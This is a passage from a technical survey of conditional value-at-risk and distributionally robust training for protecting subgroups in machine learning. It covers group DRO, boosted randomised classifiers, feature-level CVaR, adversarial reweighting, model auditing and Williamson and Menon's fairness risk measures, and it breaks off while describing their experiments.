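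Breaking the tie can also favour the less accurate classifier. Holland constructed a case with only two available classifiers. Most of the data lie at two points near the boundary between the classes, and the rest lie at one distant point. The first classifier is right about the nearby points and wrong about the distant one, and the second does the opposite. Suppose that 90% of people are at the nearby points and that the distant point is twice as far from the boundary. The first classifier has an error rate of only 10%, but it is confident when it is wrong, so each mistake has a cross-entropy of 4.02. The second has an error rate of 90%, with a cross-entropy of 2.13 per mistake because it is less confident. CVaR at 10% is therefore 4.02 for the first and 2.13 for the second, so minimising it selects the second.

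More flexible models rule out such extreme choices, but for many robust measures, training them can again produce the same decisions as minimising ordinary error. Hu and colleagues showed this for DRO with a differentiable divergence and a common surrogate loss, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model. Holland proved a similar result for measures that always increase when a loss does. Neither theorem covers CVaR. It ignores changes to losses below the threshold, so a classifier can minimise the CVaR of the surrogate without minimising the error rate. For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues proved that if DRO training settles on a classifier, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle on it too. A steeper loss penalises large losses more heavily, which makes the classifier sensitive to outliers.

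Their experiments fit this account. They trained linear models with cross-entropy on eight data sets, using a DRO method that could reweight every example separately. On all eight, its zero-one error was 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training. By their theorem, it therefore did no better on the robust version of the zero-one loss, which DRO is meant to improve. The method used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the result is only indirect evidence about CVaR.

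Holland compared CVaR with other methods on four image data sets. Holland chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out images, and the methods' test accuracies were essentially the same. For CVaR, this selected average shares between 54% and 86%, much larger than a typical minority. Tuning by CVaR of the zero-one loss would not have solved this, because below the cap it ranks the settings in the same order as accuracy.

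### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can reach almost zero loss on every training example. The average loss over the worst-off 20% of examples is then almost zero too, so CVaR training has little left to reduce. The network can still misclassify many members of a minority group in new data.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, demonstrated this with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among known groups. One of their three data sets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Waterbirds usually appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. An ordinarily trained network classified every training image correctly and 97.3% of test images, but only 60.0% of test images in the worst group. The other data sets were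 CelebA, used for recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI, used for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| To convergence, group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Stopped early, ordinary | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
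| Stopped early, group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO made almost no difference until Sagawa and colleagues stopped training before the network had fitted all the examples. A much stronger penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image data sets. Early stopping hurt ordinary training on the images, so the fairest comparison uses each method's best result. Group DRO is still ahead by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. These gains required group labels, so they don't show that CVaR would do as well without them.

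A later theory explains why reweighting can fail even though it changes every step of training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied linear models with more parameters than examples. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that training can reach fits all the examples. The weights affect the path training takes, but under squared loss every method that fits all the examples ends at those same parameters. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

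For squared loss, the argument covers CVaR whenever CVaR training drives every loss to zero. For the usual classification losses, the proof requires each example to keep some positive weight throughout training, and exact CVaR training doesn't meet this condition because it gives zero weight to examples outside the tail. The theory also assumes linear or extremely wide networks and very long training. A penalty on the parameters avoids the theory's conclusion only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower accuracy on the training data, which agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues observed. Zhai's later doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), describes the practical record of reweighting and DRO as mixed. It cites a large study in which reweighting did not beat properly tuned ordinary training on most real data sets.

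### Choosing a classifier at random

The collapse occurs only when each person's loss is either 0 or 1. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues avoid it with a randomised classifier, which draws one of several models, with fixed probabilities, for each prediction. A person's loss is then the probability of a wrong answer, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

In one example, five models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes never overlap. If one model is chosen uniformly at random for each prediction, half of the population has a 20% chance of a mistake, because one of the five models is wrong about them, and the other half has none. The average error is still 10%, but CVaR at 10% falls from 1 for any single model to 0.2 for the random mixture. More generally, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error *e*. The reweighting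 in CVaR multiplies no one's weight by more than 1/α, so CVaR is at most *e*/α, and it cannot exceed 1 because no one's chance of a mistake does. A deterministic classifier reaches the lower of these two limits.

The example overstates the case for randomising. At least four of the five models are right about each person, so a deterministic majority vote would make no mistakes. The mixture's improvement is in each person's chance of a mistake before the draws, not in the number of people who get a wrong answer. After the draws, about 10% of people have one, and the CVaR of those outcomes at 10% is again about 1. These chances matter for groups because a large group's actual error rate will be close to its members' average chance of a mistake. In the example, no group containing 10% or more of the people has an average above 20%.

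However, CVaR can fall without reducing the worst group's error rate. Classifier A is wrong about half of the 20% group. Mixing it equally with a classifier that is wrong about the other half gives every member of the group a 50% chance of being misclassified. CVaR at 10% drops from 1 to 0.5, but the group's error rate stays at 50%.

### Boosting and the α-AdaLPBoost algorithm

To find a good mixture, Zhai and colleagues turned to boosting, a family of methods that train models one after another and give more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. LPBoost is a version that chooses the weights by linear programming. Let $\ell_i^t$ be 1 if model *t* is wrong about example *i* and 0 otherwise, let $\lambda_t$ be the probability of drawing model *t*, and let $w_i$ be the weight on example *i*. The example weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(α*n*), which is the density cap from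 the subgroup formula. Then

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{w}\,\sum_i w_i \sum_t \lambda_t \ell_i^t \;=\; \max_{w}\,\min_{t}\,\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i^t$$

The left side is the lowest CVaR that any mixture of the models can achieve. The right side is the error of the best single model under the weights that make that error largest. In the five-model example, these weights are spread evenly over the half of the population that faces some risk. Each model misclassifies a fifth of that half, so both sides equal 0.2. Lowering CVaR further requires adding a model that does well under the hardest weights, and LPBoost does this repeatedly.

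LPBoost needs a new set of models for each α. The α-AdaLPBoost algorithm trains one set for all values:

1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a model on the weighted examples and record which ones it gets wrong.
3. Multiply the weight of each of those examples by $e^{\eta}$ (here *e* is the constant 2.718…), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Zhai and colleagues set η to 1, so a mistake multiplies a weight by about 2.7 before rescaling.
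4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *T* models.
5. Choose α, then find the drawing probabilities that give the lowest CVaR on a validation set, using linear programming.

Only the last step depends on α. If step 2 always produces a model whose weighted error is at most *g*, then an equal mixture of enough models has a training CVaR of at most *g* plus a small margin. For 50,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, this guarantee requires at least 500 models.

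Zhai and colleagues used mixtures of 50 or 100 models. They tested the algorithm on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending; the hair-colour task in CelebA; and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. They ran each experiment five times and compared the mixture with a single network from ordinary training. For small α, the mixture had a much lower CVaR of the zero-one loss on test data for all four datasets. For large α, the two were nearly equal because the algorithm put almost all the probability on the first model, which came from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm matched a regularised version of LPBoost. Most of the improvement came from the first 30 models, which took three to six times as long to train as one network.

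These results are consistent, but the comparison favours the mixture because, at equal average error, a randomised classifier cannot do worse than a deterministic one on this measure. Zhai and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a majority vote of the same models. They also did not report error rates by race or sex, although the COMPAS and CelebA datasets would have allowed it.

Zhai and colleagues noted that people can exploit a randomised classifier by trying again. If one model in five would wrongly approve an applicant and the bank makes a fresh draw each time, the chance of at least one approval in five applications is 67%. They also noted that the mixture improved the tail by lowering accuracy on examples from the majority. Unless average accuracy rises, improving the tail must lower accuracy elsewhere, and they left open how much of this trade-off is fair. Like other methods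 that concentrate on high losses, theirs is sensitive to outliers, which they suggested trimming.

Later work has kept the ensemble as its central idea but dropped the random draw. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's last layer with several classifiers, each trained to rely on different features and examples from the others. Across nine data sets, the method often achieved higher worst-group accuracy than the best earlier methods. This is direct evidence about named groups, which the CVaR curves for α-AdaLPBoost do not provide. But the method works by making the classifiers diverse, so its results provide little evidence about minimising CVaR.

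## Limiting the subgroups to those that features can describe

The worst subgroup in individual-level CVaR can be just the people the classifier got wrong. They may have nothing in common except the mistake, and nobody could identify them before knowing the correct answers. A bank has more reason to worry about subgroups it could describe in advance, such as applicants under 25 with short credit histories. Restricting CVaR to such subgroups gives a lower and often more informative number, but the guarantee for hidden groups then needs an extra assumption.

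### Averaging among people with the same features

Let *X* be a person's features and *Y* the correct answer. Two applicants with identical files can turn out differently, one repaying and the other defaulting, and a classifier that treats them alike is then right about one and wrong about the other. Let μ(*x*) be the average loss among people with features *x*:

$$\mu(x) = E[L \mid X = x]$$

The narrower measure replaces each person's loss with this average, then takes CVaR as before:

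$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(X)) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

We can call the CVaR of μ(*X*) feature-level CVaR. Duchi and colleagues showed that it equals the highest average loss in any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population and whose membership depends only on *X*. The proof is the same as for individual-level CVaR, with μ(*X*) in place of *L*.

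Papers use conflicting names for these measures. Duchi and colleagues call training on the narrower measure "marginal" DRO, because only the distribution of features shifts, whereas *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses "marginal CVaR" for the ordinary kind. That paper also describes a measure that reverses the order of operations, taking the CVaR of the possible losses at each *x* and then averaging over people. This measures how bad a typical person's loss could be by chance, so it does not limit a subgroup's average loss.

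Feature-level CVaR never exceeds individual-level CVaR. Suppose a reweighting of the population gives everyone with features *x* the same weight *h*(*x*). Then E[*h*(*X*)*L*] = E[*h*(*X*)μ(*X*)], because averaging losses among people with equal weights leaves the total unchanged. Feature-level CVaR is therefore the maximum of the same quantity over fewer reweightings, and

$$E[L] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(X)) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)$$

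The last two are equal when the features determine the answer exactly.

Individual-level and feature-level CVaR can also be far apart. Suppose random clerical mistakes flip 10% of the labels, and a classifier always predicts the original label. It disagrees with the recorded label for 10% of people, so individual-level CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. But the mistakes are equally common at all feature values, so μ(*x*) is 0.1 everywhere. Every subgroup that features can describe therefore has an error rate of 10%, and feature-level CVaR is 0.1 at every α.

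The narrower measure can also separate classifiers that individual-level CVaR ranks only by overall error. In the earlier example, classifier A is wrong about half of a 20% group and nobody else, and classifier B is wrong about 10% of everyone. If the features identify who is in the group, and mistakes fall at random within each group, then at α = 0.2 feature-level CVaR is 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, although individual-level CVaR is 0.5 for both. This difference disappears if the features determine every correct answer, because μ(*x*) is then always 0 or 1.

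### When membership matters beyond the features

Suppose that 20% of people belong to a hidden group that is equally common at all feature values. Members have the opposite label from other people with the same features, and the classifier predicts the label of the other 80%, so the group's error rate is 1. But at every *x* the classifier is wrong about one person in five, so μ(*x*) is 0.2 and feature-level CVaR is 0.2 at every α. Individual-level CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1, so it still bounds the group's error rate.

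For feature-level CVaR to cover a hidden group *G*, members and non-members with the same features *X* must have the same average loss, although members may have different features from other people overall. The group's average loss is then the average of μ(*X*) over its members, which cannot exceed feature-level CVaR if the group's share is at least α.

Duchi and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the distribution of *Y* given *X* is the same in every subpopulation. This is plausible when annotators label an image based only on the image itself. It is doubtful when the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because income and location may affect the outcome, vary with race, and be missing from the data.

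Data on *X* and *Y* alone cannot show whether the assumption holds. If the clerk had mistakenly flipped 20% of labels, every combination of features and label would be just as common as in the example with the hidden group. Choosing the narrower measure therefore means judging, from outside knowledge, that the unexplained errors are mostly due to chance.

A partial violation weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If learning someone's hidden characteristics would change their expected loss by at most δ once *X* is known, then

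$$\text{group's average loss} \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu(X)) + \delta$$

In the hidden-group example, δ is 0.8, so the bound is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which equals the group's actual error rate. Duchi and colleagues built a version of their training method that uses δ, which the user must supply. At δ = 0, the method protects only subgroups that features describe, and as δ grows, it approaches training on individual losses. In a simulation with a hidden variable, higher settings of δ gave lower worst-case losses as the variable's real influence increased.

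### Training against shifts in the features

Computing feature-level CVaR requires μ(*x*), the average loss among people with features *x*, but a data set usually has one outcome per person. If no two people in the data set have identical features, each average is one person's own loss, and the estimate becomes individual-level CVaR.

Some tasks allow repeated answers, for instance when several annotators label the same picture. Duchi and colleagues proved that with *n* pictures and *m* labels for each, the estimation error is at most of order 1/√min(*m*, *n*). Loan applicants repay or default only once, so for them the method has to borrow information from people with similar features. This requires assuming that losses have a fixed maximum and that the loss and its average change gradually with the features:

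$$|\mu(x)-\mu(x')| \;\le\; K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The smoothness constant *K* limits how much the average loss can differ between people whose features are a given distance apart. The method uses this limit through the identity

$$E\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big] = \max_{0\le h\le 1} E\big[h(X)(L-\eta)\big]$$

The best *h* is 1 where μ(*x*) exceeds η and 0 elsewhere, so it selects a subgroup by its features. In a finite sample, an unrestricted *h* could single out each person whose loss was high by chance. Duchi and colleagues therefore allow only functions that change gradually, so that people with similar features get similar weights.

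The version of the problem used for computation lets loss move from one person to another, with a penalty that rises with *K* and with the distance between them. An isolated high loss spreads out over the low losses around it, while a cluster of high losses stays in place. If *K* is zero, moving loss carries no penalty and the method reduces to ordinary training, whereas if *K* is very large, no loss moves and the method trains on individual losses. Duchi and colleagues also replace the average excess over η with its root mean square, which gives an upper bound on feature-level CVaR and worked better in their simulations.

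The theoretical guarantee improves slowly with more data. With ten features, its error term shrinks as *n*^(−1/11), where *n* is the number of examples, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many examples. Duchi and colleagues consider this rate pessimistic, and their simulations support that view. In the simulations, 15% of people had a negative first feature *x* and an outcome of exactly |*x*|, while the other 85% had a positive *x* and an outcome of *x* plus random noise. A linear model without a constant term cannot fit both groups.

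Ordinary training fits the majority, and its average error is 1 for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. Individual-level CVaR concentrates on majority members with unusually large noise, which no model could predict. The feature-based method had the lowest loss on the worst 5% of the population once there were more than 1,000 examples, even with 50 features. When trained for a share of 30% and tested at other shares, it stayed within 1.2 times the loss of a model fitted with knowledge of the two groups. These simulations satisfy the method's central assumption, since the noise is random and the minority can be identified from the features.

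Duchi and colleagues ran a more realistic test on human judgements of word similarity. Thirteen people had rated each pair of words from 0 to 10, and error was measured against the average rating. All methods had low average error, but on the worst 5% or so of pairs, ordinary training did little better than random prediction. Training on individual losses cut that error by nearly half, and the feature-based method cut it further. Duchi and colleagues also trained models to predict the quality of red wines and tested them on white wines, a shift that the feature-based method's theory does not cover. The feature-based method still had the lowest tail losses.

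The results for demographic groups are weaker. On the COMPAS reoffending data, Duchi and colleagues divided defendants into two groups in seven ways, such as Black and not Black, and recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates for each division. They set α to 0.4 and averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the work by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, also reports results for larger smoothness constants. The table gives the error of ordinary training in percent and each alternative's difference from it in percentage points.

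| Division by | Ordinary training | Individual-level CVaR | *K* = 0.001 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +8.2 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 | −2.2 | +2.7 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 | +0.5 | +7.1 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | −2.1 | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 | −0.2 | +10.1 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | −1.9 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
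| Misdemeanor | 37.6 | +5.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +7.3 |

Individual-level CVaR raised the worse side's error on all seven divisions. The feature-based method with *K* = 0.001 lowered it on six, by 1.1 to 2.6 points, but not on the division by youth, where the error was highest to begin with. With *K* = 100, the method did worse than individual-level CVaR on every division. The final version of the paper lists only 0.01 and 0.001, the two values that helped on most divisions, but someone choosing *K* without seeing the test results might have chosen badly. The models' features also included the demographic attributes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when those attributes are missing.

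### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, limit the subgroups by simplicity instead of smoothness. They train two models in alternation. The learner is the classifier itself. The adversary receives each person's features and correct label and returns a score *f* between 0 and 1, which the method turns into a weight:

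$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}$$

The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its predictions to lower it. Since the second term averages 1, the learner in effect minimises the ordinary average loss plus a weighted average loss that gives more weight to people with high scores.

In the experiments, the adversary was a linear model with its output squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. It can put weight on, for example, people with low incomes who repaid, but it cannot pick out scattered individual mistakes. Because it uses the label, it can also pick out subgroups that *X* alone cannot describe. The method has no α and gives no bound on any group's loss. It helps a group only if the adversary's simple rule can locate the errors in that group.

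Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on Adult (predicting income), LSAC (law school admission) and COMPAS, after removing race and sex from the features. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They compared the method with χ²-DRO, tuned either as Hashimoto and colleagues proposed when they introduced it or for the best overall AUC. The table gives the lowest AUC of any protected group, averaged over ten runs.

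| Data | Ordinary training | χ²-DRO, original tuning | χ²-DRO, tuned for AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting beat χ²-DRO throughout, but it did only slightly better than ordinary training on two data sets and worse on COMPAS. The largest gain was for the smallest group in Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. χ²-DRO tuned for AUC reached 0.933 for that group, so most of this gain did not depend on the adversary. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks people within a group, not how many of them it misclassifies or selects at a given cutoff.

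Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result partly to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model could predict race from the features and label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because always guessing the largest group also gives high accuracy when that group dominates. They also suspect errors in the COMPAS labels. When they flipped labels at random in Adult, their method and χ²-DRO set for a 20% share performed about equally until more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Beyond that, the performance of χ²-DRO fell much further.

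Narrowing the gap between groups does not always improve the worst group's performance. Min-Diff, which uses group labels to equalise error rates, reduced the difference between the sexes' false positive rates to between 0.02 and 0.05. On Adult, however, its lowest group AUC was 0.835, below that of ordinary training. On LSAC, its lowest group AUC was 0.805, above that of adversarial reweighting.

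### Auditing a finished model

Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are hard to evaluate in real applications, where group labels are missing. Li, Namkoong and Xia address evaluation alone, with a procedure that estimates a trained model's worst average loss over subgroups defined by attributes *Z*, which the auditor chooses. The procedure works with any model, including large neural networks, whereas the training method of Duchi and colleagues needs *n*² extra variables, or 100 million for 10,000 people.

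The choice of *Z* determines which subgroups count. If *Z* contains all the features and the correct answer, the result is individual-level CVaR, and if *Z* is a single category such as race, it is group-level CVaR. Adding an attribute to *Z* never lowers the true CVaR, because it allows more subgroups. *Z* can also include information that the model doesn't use.

The estimate has two stages, a prediction of losses and a calculation of their tail:

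1. Take data that played no part in training the model, and divide them into several equal parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the rest, fit a second model that predicts the first model's loss from *Z*.
3. In the part set aside, compute the CVaR of the predicted losses.
4. Find the people there whose predicted losses are in the highest α share, and add the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.
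5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Steps 3 and 4 together give roughly the average actual loss of the people whom the second model placed in the worst-off share. If the second model overestimates their losses, step 4 corrects the overestimate. But if it selects the wrong people, the audit measures a subgroup that is better off than the worst-off one, and the estimate tends to be too low.

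Li, Namkoong and Xia proved that the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√*n* even when the error of the loss predictions shrinks more slowly, as long as it shrinks faster than *n*^(−1/3). The theorem also gives confidence intervals for large samples. It requires the average losses μ(*Z*) to vary continuously around the VaR threshold, which rules out a *Z* with only a few categories. Regardless of the number of attributes, a separate bound for finite samples depends on how accurately the second model predicts losses on new data.

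As with individual losses, an auditor can set an acceptable loss and report the smallest share at which the CVaR of μ(*Z*) stays within it. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this share, α\*, a certificate of robustness, and a smaller one is better. For the classifier with 10% random label errors, individual-level CVaR is 0.1/α. If the acceptable error rate is 15%, the certificate is 67%, which makes the classifier look unreliable for anything but large majorities. With *Z* = *X* the certificate is 0, because every subgroup that features describe has an error rate of 10%. The certificate can also mislead. In the example with the hidden group, it is again 0 if the acceptable error rate is 25%, although the classifier is wrong about every member of a group that makes up a fifth of the population.

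In a simulation where the true value was known, the estimates converged on it as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000. Li, Namkoong and Xia then audited four models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients, using all the patients' features as *Z*. Earlier research had found that simple linear regression was as accurate on average as more complex models. This also held in the audit for the worst-off subgroups, down to subgroups of 5% of the patients. But every model did badly on these subgroups, with squared errors up to six times the average.

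A second experiment tested whether an audit could identify the model that would perform best on later data. Four neural networks classified land use in satellite images, each with about 60% accuracy on held-out images taken up to 2013. A DenseNet trained with a penalty meant to make it robust had the lowest average cross-entropy, 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a network based on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs. But in the audit, which took *Z* from each image's location and other metadata, the CLIP network did best on small subgroups.

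On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. All four were least accurate on images from Africa, where CLIP was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. Selecting a network by the audit therefore worked better than selecting by average loss. But this is a single choice among four networks, and earlier work had found CLIP unusually robust. No bound on subgroups of the earlier images could have guaranteed the result, because the later images were not one of those subgroups.

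*KAISEN* (2026), which uses synthetic data to test a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, points out that an audit can find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the subgroup was too small for the test to detect one. The printed output is the same in all three cases. In the procedure of Li, Namkoong and Xia, the audit examines the wrong features when *Z* omits whatever sets the badly served people apart.

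Later work also replaces the estimate with a test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model performs acceptably on every subgroup above a chosen size. The auditor does not have to fix the sampling plan in advance and can choose new test cases based on earlier results. Rejecting the hypothesis establishes that the model performs unacceptably on some subgroup, but does not provide an estimate of which subgroup is worst or how badly the model performs on it.

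## Conditional value-at-risk across groups whose members are known

An organisation that knows which group each person belongs to can apply CVaR to the groups' average losses. Under the zero-one loss, this group-level CVaR does not depend only on the overall error rate, because a group's error rate can be any number from 0 to 1. At α = 0.2, individual-level CVaR is the same for the earlier classifiers A and B, although all of A's mistakes fall on a group that makes up 20% of the population. Group-level CVaR is 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.12 for C, which are their worst-group error rates. However, group-level CVaR protects only the groups that the organisation has identified and recorded.

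Robert Williamson and Aditya Menon developed the theory of this version in *Fairness risk measures*. They asked which ways of combining the groups' losses into one number make sensible training objectives, and took most of the answer from finance.

### Group losses as a random variable

The average loss of a randomly chosen person's group is a random variable, *Z*. If four equally large groups have average losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, then *Z* takes each of these values with probability 1/4. Its mean, 0.15, is the average loss in the whole population, so ordinary training minimises the mean of *Z* regardless of its spread.

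Williamson and Menon call a classifier perfectly fair if *Z* is constant, meaning that every group has the same average loss. Under the zero-one loss this means equal error rates. A classifier is approximately fair if some measure of the spread of *Z* is small, and the training objective adds that measure to the mean:

$$\text{mean of } Z + \lambda \times \text{deviation of } Z$$

The number λ sets how much average loss the modeller will give up for a smaller spread.

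The standard deviation is an obvious choice for the deviation, and for two equally large groups it is half the gap between their losses. However, it can make the objective rise when one group's loss falls and the other groups' losses stay the same. Suppose that all four groups have a loss of 0.30 and a new classifier cuts one group's loss to zero without affecting the others. The mean falls to 0.225, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.13, so with λ = 1 the objective rises from 0.30 to 0.355. Training to minimize this objective would therefore favor the old classifier over the new one.

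### The seven axioms

To exclude objectives with such faults, Williamson and Menon require a "fairness risk measure" to satisfy seven axioms:

1. **Convexity.** If each group's loss is a blend of its losses under two classifiers, the measure is at most the same blend of the two classifiers' measures.
2. **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every group's loss doubles the measure.
3. **Monotonicity.** If no group's loss rises, the measure does not rise.
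4. **Lower semicontinuity.** If a sequence of group losses approaches a limit and the measure never exceeds some value along the way, it does not exceed that value at the limit.
5. **Translation invariance.** Adding 0.1 to every group's loss adds 0.1 to the measure.
6. **Aversity.** The measure is higher than the mean unless all groups have the same loss.
7. **Law invariance.** The measure depends only on how losses are distributed, not on which group has which loss.

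Measures that satisfy the first five are known in finance as coherent measures of risk.

Williamson and Menon want the measure to be convex mainly because dividing people into finer groups could otherwise make it smaller. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) gives the same reason for its own family of measures. VaR is not convex and has this problem. In the four-group example, VaR at a 20% share is 0.30. Splitting the worst-off group into halves with losses of 0.10 and 0.50 changes nobody's loss, but only 12.5% of people now belong to a group with a loss above 0.15, so VaR falls to 0.15. An organisation could therefore halve its reported figure by recording more detail about the people it serves worst. CVaR at 20% rises from 0.30 to 0.37 after the same split.

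Convexity also makes training easier. Because conditional value-at-risk is convex and monotone, the whole objective is convex in the classifier's parameters whenever each group's loss is, and any local minimum is then a global one. The group losses are convex for linear models with the usual surrogate losses, but not for neural networks.

The objective based on the standard deviation fails the monotonicity axiom, as the example with the improved group showed. Williamson and Menon mistakenly write that it fails the convexity axiom, but the standard deviation is convex by the triangle inequality. The practical conclusion still holds, because the argument about training needs both axioms.

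Aversity makes this a measure of fairness. It rules out the ordinary average, which gives the same score to group losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 as to a loss of 0.15 in every group.

Law invariance is more open to dispute. It means that if two groups are equally large, exchanging their losses leaves the measure unchanged, so a disadvantage for men counts as much as the same disadvantage for women. Someone who thinks past discrimination gives a group a stronger claim would object. Williamson and Menon offer a way to act on this view by replacing the groups' population shares with chosen weights. Positive homogeneity is the only axiom they regard as inessential, but they do not claim that every legitimate measure must satisfy all seven.

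### Mean plus deviation, and the CVaR objective

By a theorem of Rockafellar and Uryasev, every measure that satisfies these axioms is the mean plus a deviation that is zero only when all groups have the same loss. For CVaR the deviation is CVaR minus the mean, so minimising group-level CVaR means minimising the average loss plus the amount by which the worst-off groups exceed it. In the four-group example:

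| Share α | Groups in the tail | CVaR | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All four | 0.150 | 0 |
| 75% | The worst three | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| 50% | The worst two | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 37.5% | The worst and half of the next | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| 25% or less | The worst | 0.300 | 0.150 |

Conditional value-at-risk ranges from the average loss over all groups to the loss of the single worst group. Williamson and Menon connect the average, when all groups have equal weight, with the economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. The loss of the worst group matches Rawls's principle. Intermediate shares may be closer to what people want. Williamson and Menon cite an experiment by Traub and colleagues, published in 2005, in which a rule between Harsanyi's and Rawls's best fitted people's choices between total benefit and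 fairness.

The training objective is the threshold formula with groups in place of individuals:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_g w_g\,\big(L_g(\theta)-\eta\big)_+\Big\}$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of group *g* and $w_g$ is its weight. For a fixed η, any group with an average loss below η adds nothing to the objective, so training concentrates on the others.

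The choice of weights affects small groups most. If the weights are population shares and the worst-off group makes up at least α of the population, group-level CVaR equals the worst-group loss. If the worst-off group is smaller than that, its loss is averaged with the next-worst group's. For example, if a group with a loss of 0.30 makes up 5% of people and the next-worst group, with a loss of 0.15, is large, CVaR at 20% is 0.19. Williamson and Menon's formula for real data avoids this by giving every group the same weight, so α is a share of the groups rather than of the people. The estimate for a very small group then has as much influence as any other, even if it is based on a handful of cases.

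Here too, a lower CVaR can come with a wider gap between groups, although Williamson and Menon write that minimising this objective "tightens the range" of the groups' losses. If the four losses become 0.01, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.29, CVaR at 50% falls from 0.225 to 0.215, while the gap between the best and worst groups grows from 0.25 to 0.28.

### Several attributes and continuous attributes

The objective works for any number of groups. Williamson and Menon cover several attributes by defining a group for each combination, so two sexes and five racial categories give ten groups. They suggest weighting each combination by the product of its attributes' weights. If one sex has a weight of 50% and one racial category a weight of 20%, their combination gets 10%, even if it makes up 2% of the population.

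For a continuous attribute, such as income, the sum over groups becomes an integral over incomes. In a data set, however, nearly everyone has a different exact income, so the average loss at a given income can only be estimated from the one person who has it, and each person becomes a separate group. With equal weights, the objective then becomes individual-level CVaR, which does not depend on income. It still gives an upper bound on the average loss of every sufficiently large group, but that bound can be loose. To get a measure specific to income, the modeller has to group people with similar incomes, for example into bands.

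Individual-level CVaR had already appeared in machine learning for other reasons. Williamson and Menon point out that it is the objective of a method proposed for robustness, which trains on the highest losses. They also point out that the ν-SVM, a linear classification method from 2000, minimises the CVaR of a different per-person loss.

### Williamson and Menon's experiments

Williamson and Menon tested the objective on an artificial data set with two features and on the Adult income data, divided by gender. They trained linear models on the squared hinge loss, which is zero once a prediction is correct by a set margin and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. They used nine shares, from 90% down to 10%, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of 80% training and 20% test data.

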